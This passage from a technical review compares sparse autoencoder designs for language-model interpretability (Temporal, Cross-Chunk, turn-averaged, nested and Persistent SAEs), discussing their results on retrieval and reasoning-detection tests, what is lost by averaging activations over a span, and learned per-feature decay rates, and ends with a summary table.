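The Temporal SAE's pass rate of only 16.8% does not establish that the contrastive loss failed, because the sample covered the whole dictionary and the loss applies to only a fifth of it. A rate of 35% in that fifth and 12% elsewhere would also average about 17%. The paper's version also differs from the original Temporal SAE. It gives the high-level reconstruction a quarter of the full reconstruction's weight, instead of equal weight, and multiplies the similarities in the contrastive loss by ten. Sampling the high-level features separately would be a fairer test.

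### Finding related passages and reasoning

The retrieval test measured how well an SAE's features could match a chunk with another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared few words, so matching by vocabulary was difficult. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level designs. A random ranking would do so 0.7% of the time.

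Cross-Chunk had an advantage here because it is trained to predict one part of a document from another. It also did best on a task less similar to its training, assigning scientific papers from later years to their fields, with 82.9% accuracy.

The reasoning test is more relevant to token features. Ma and colleagues found that supposed reasoning features often respond to words such as "wait". *Beyond Token Scale* tests this with passages that a language model wrote to show five kinds of reasoning. One kind is backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each SAE, the researchers chose one feature per kind and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then rewrote the passages to keep the reasoning but remove the words that usually signal it.

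On the rewritten passages, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The token-level features therefore fired on backtracking without its usual words at about the false-positive rate allowed on ordinary text.

However, the test itself accounts for part of the gap. The rewriting removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, but no one looked for words or phrases that had activated the Mean-Chunk feature. Removing those too would make the comparison fairer. On the original passages, where the familiar words were still present, the Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning across the five kinds.

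### What averaging loses

A chunk-level feature has one strength for the whole span. It can show that a passage involves backtracking, but not at which word the plan changed. It can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" only through the word-order information in the language model's activations. The reconstruction also can't replace the activation at each position, so the usual test of added cross-entropy doesn't apply.

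*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) measured this loss in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using SAEs that read the average activation over one turn of a conversation. When such an SAE was given individual activations instead, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations. Returning all zeros would have given a ratio of 1, and an ordinary SAE reached 0.16.

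Given only the descriptions of a turn's turn-averaged features, a language model picked the right turn from ten candidates 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best method using ordinary features. But when asked which list described the turn's overall character more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. Specific words are useful for identifying a text but less informative about its tone or purpose.

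A single SAE can represent both levels. Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE in which half of the features reconstruct the turn's average and the whole dictionary reconstructs each activation. Its error on individual activations was 0.167, almost the same as the ordinary SAE's 0.162. In most of their comparisons, though, its descriptions of whole turns were less complete than those from an SAE trained only on averages.

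### Letting each feature learn how long it lasts

The Temporal SAE decides before training which features should be slow. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns this separately for each feature:

$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\, h_{t-1,j} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, z_{t,j}$$

The decoder uses $h_{t,j}$ instead of the current strength $z_{t,j}$. A feature with $\lambda_j$ near 0 reflects only the current position, while one with $\lambda_j$ near 1 carries its earlier strength forward.

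Training sorted the features into fast and slow without labels. In Gemma 2 2B, $\lambda_j$ was about 0.000002 for a feature for "In" at the start of a sentence and 0.92 for a cosmology feature. Most features were fast. A probe that used only the slowest features predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as a probe that used features Luo and colleagues had chosen with the subject labels.

Even slow decay, at 0.92 per token, halves a feature's strength in about eight tokens unless the feature fires again. So the cosmology feature must keep firing to stay active through a long passage, which it can do because the language model's activations continue to represent the topic.

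### Comparisons with a lookup table

None of these five papers compares its design with a lookup table. Their baselines are mostly ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and two of the papers also test the Temporal SAE. The published results therefore can't show whether timing or vocabulary is the better basis for separating tokens from context.

A Temporal SAE could also use a per-token lookup table, with the decoder adding the current token's row to both reconstructions. Training would then put less pressure on the high-level features to represent the token, which might resolve the conflict between the two parts of the loss. Researchers could test this directly by training the model with and without the table and trying to recover the token from the high-level features of each version.

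| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned | Reconstructs each position? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized SAE | One table row per vocabulary item | The rows and the dictionary | Yes | GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B |
| Temporal SAE | Which 20% of features should change slowly | What the features in each group represent | Yes | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | A split into predictable and new parts | The attention layer and a shared dictionary | Yes, but only the new part is sparse | Gemma 2 2B, Llama |
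| Chunk-level SAEs | Span lengths and what to reconstruct | A dictionary for whole spans | No | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The turn as the unit | A dictionary for whole turns | No, except in the nested version | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
| Persistent SAE | The rule by which strengths decay | The dictionary and each feature's rate of decay | Yes | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B |
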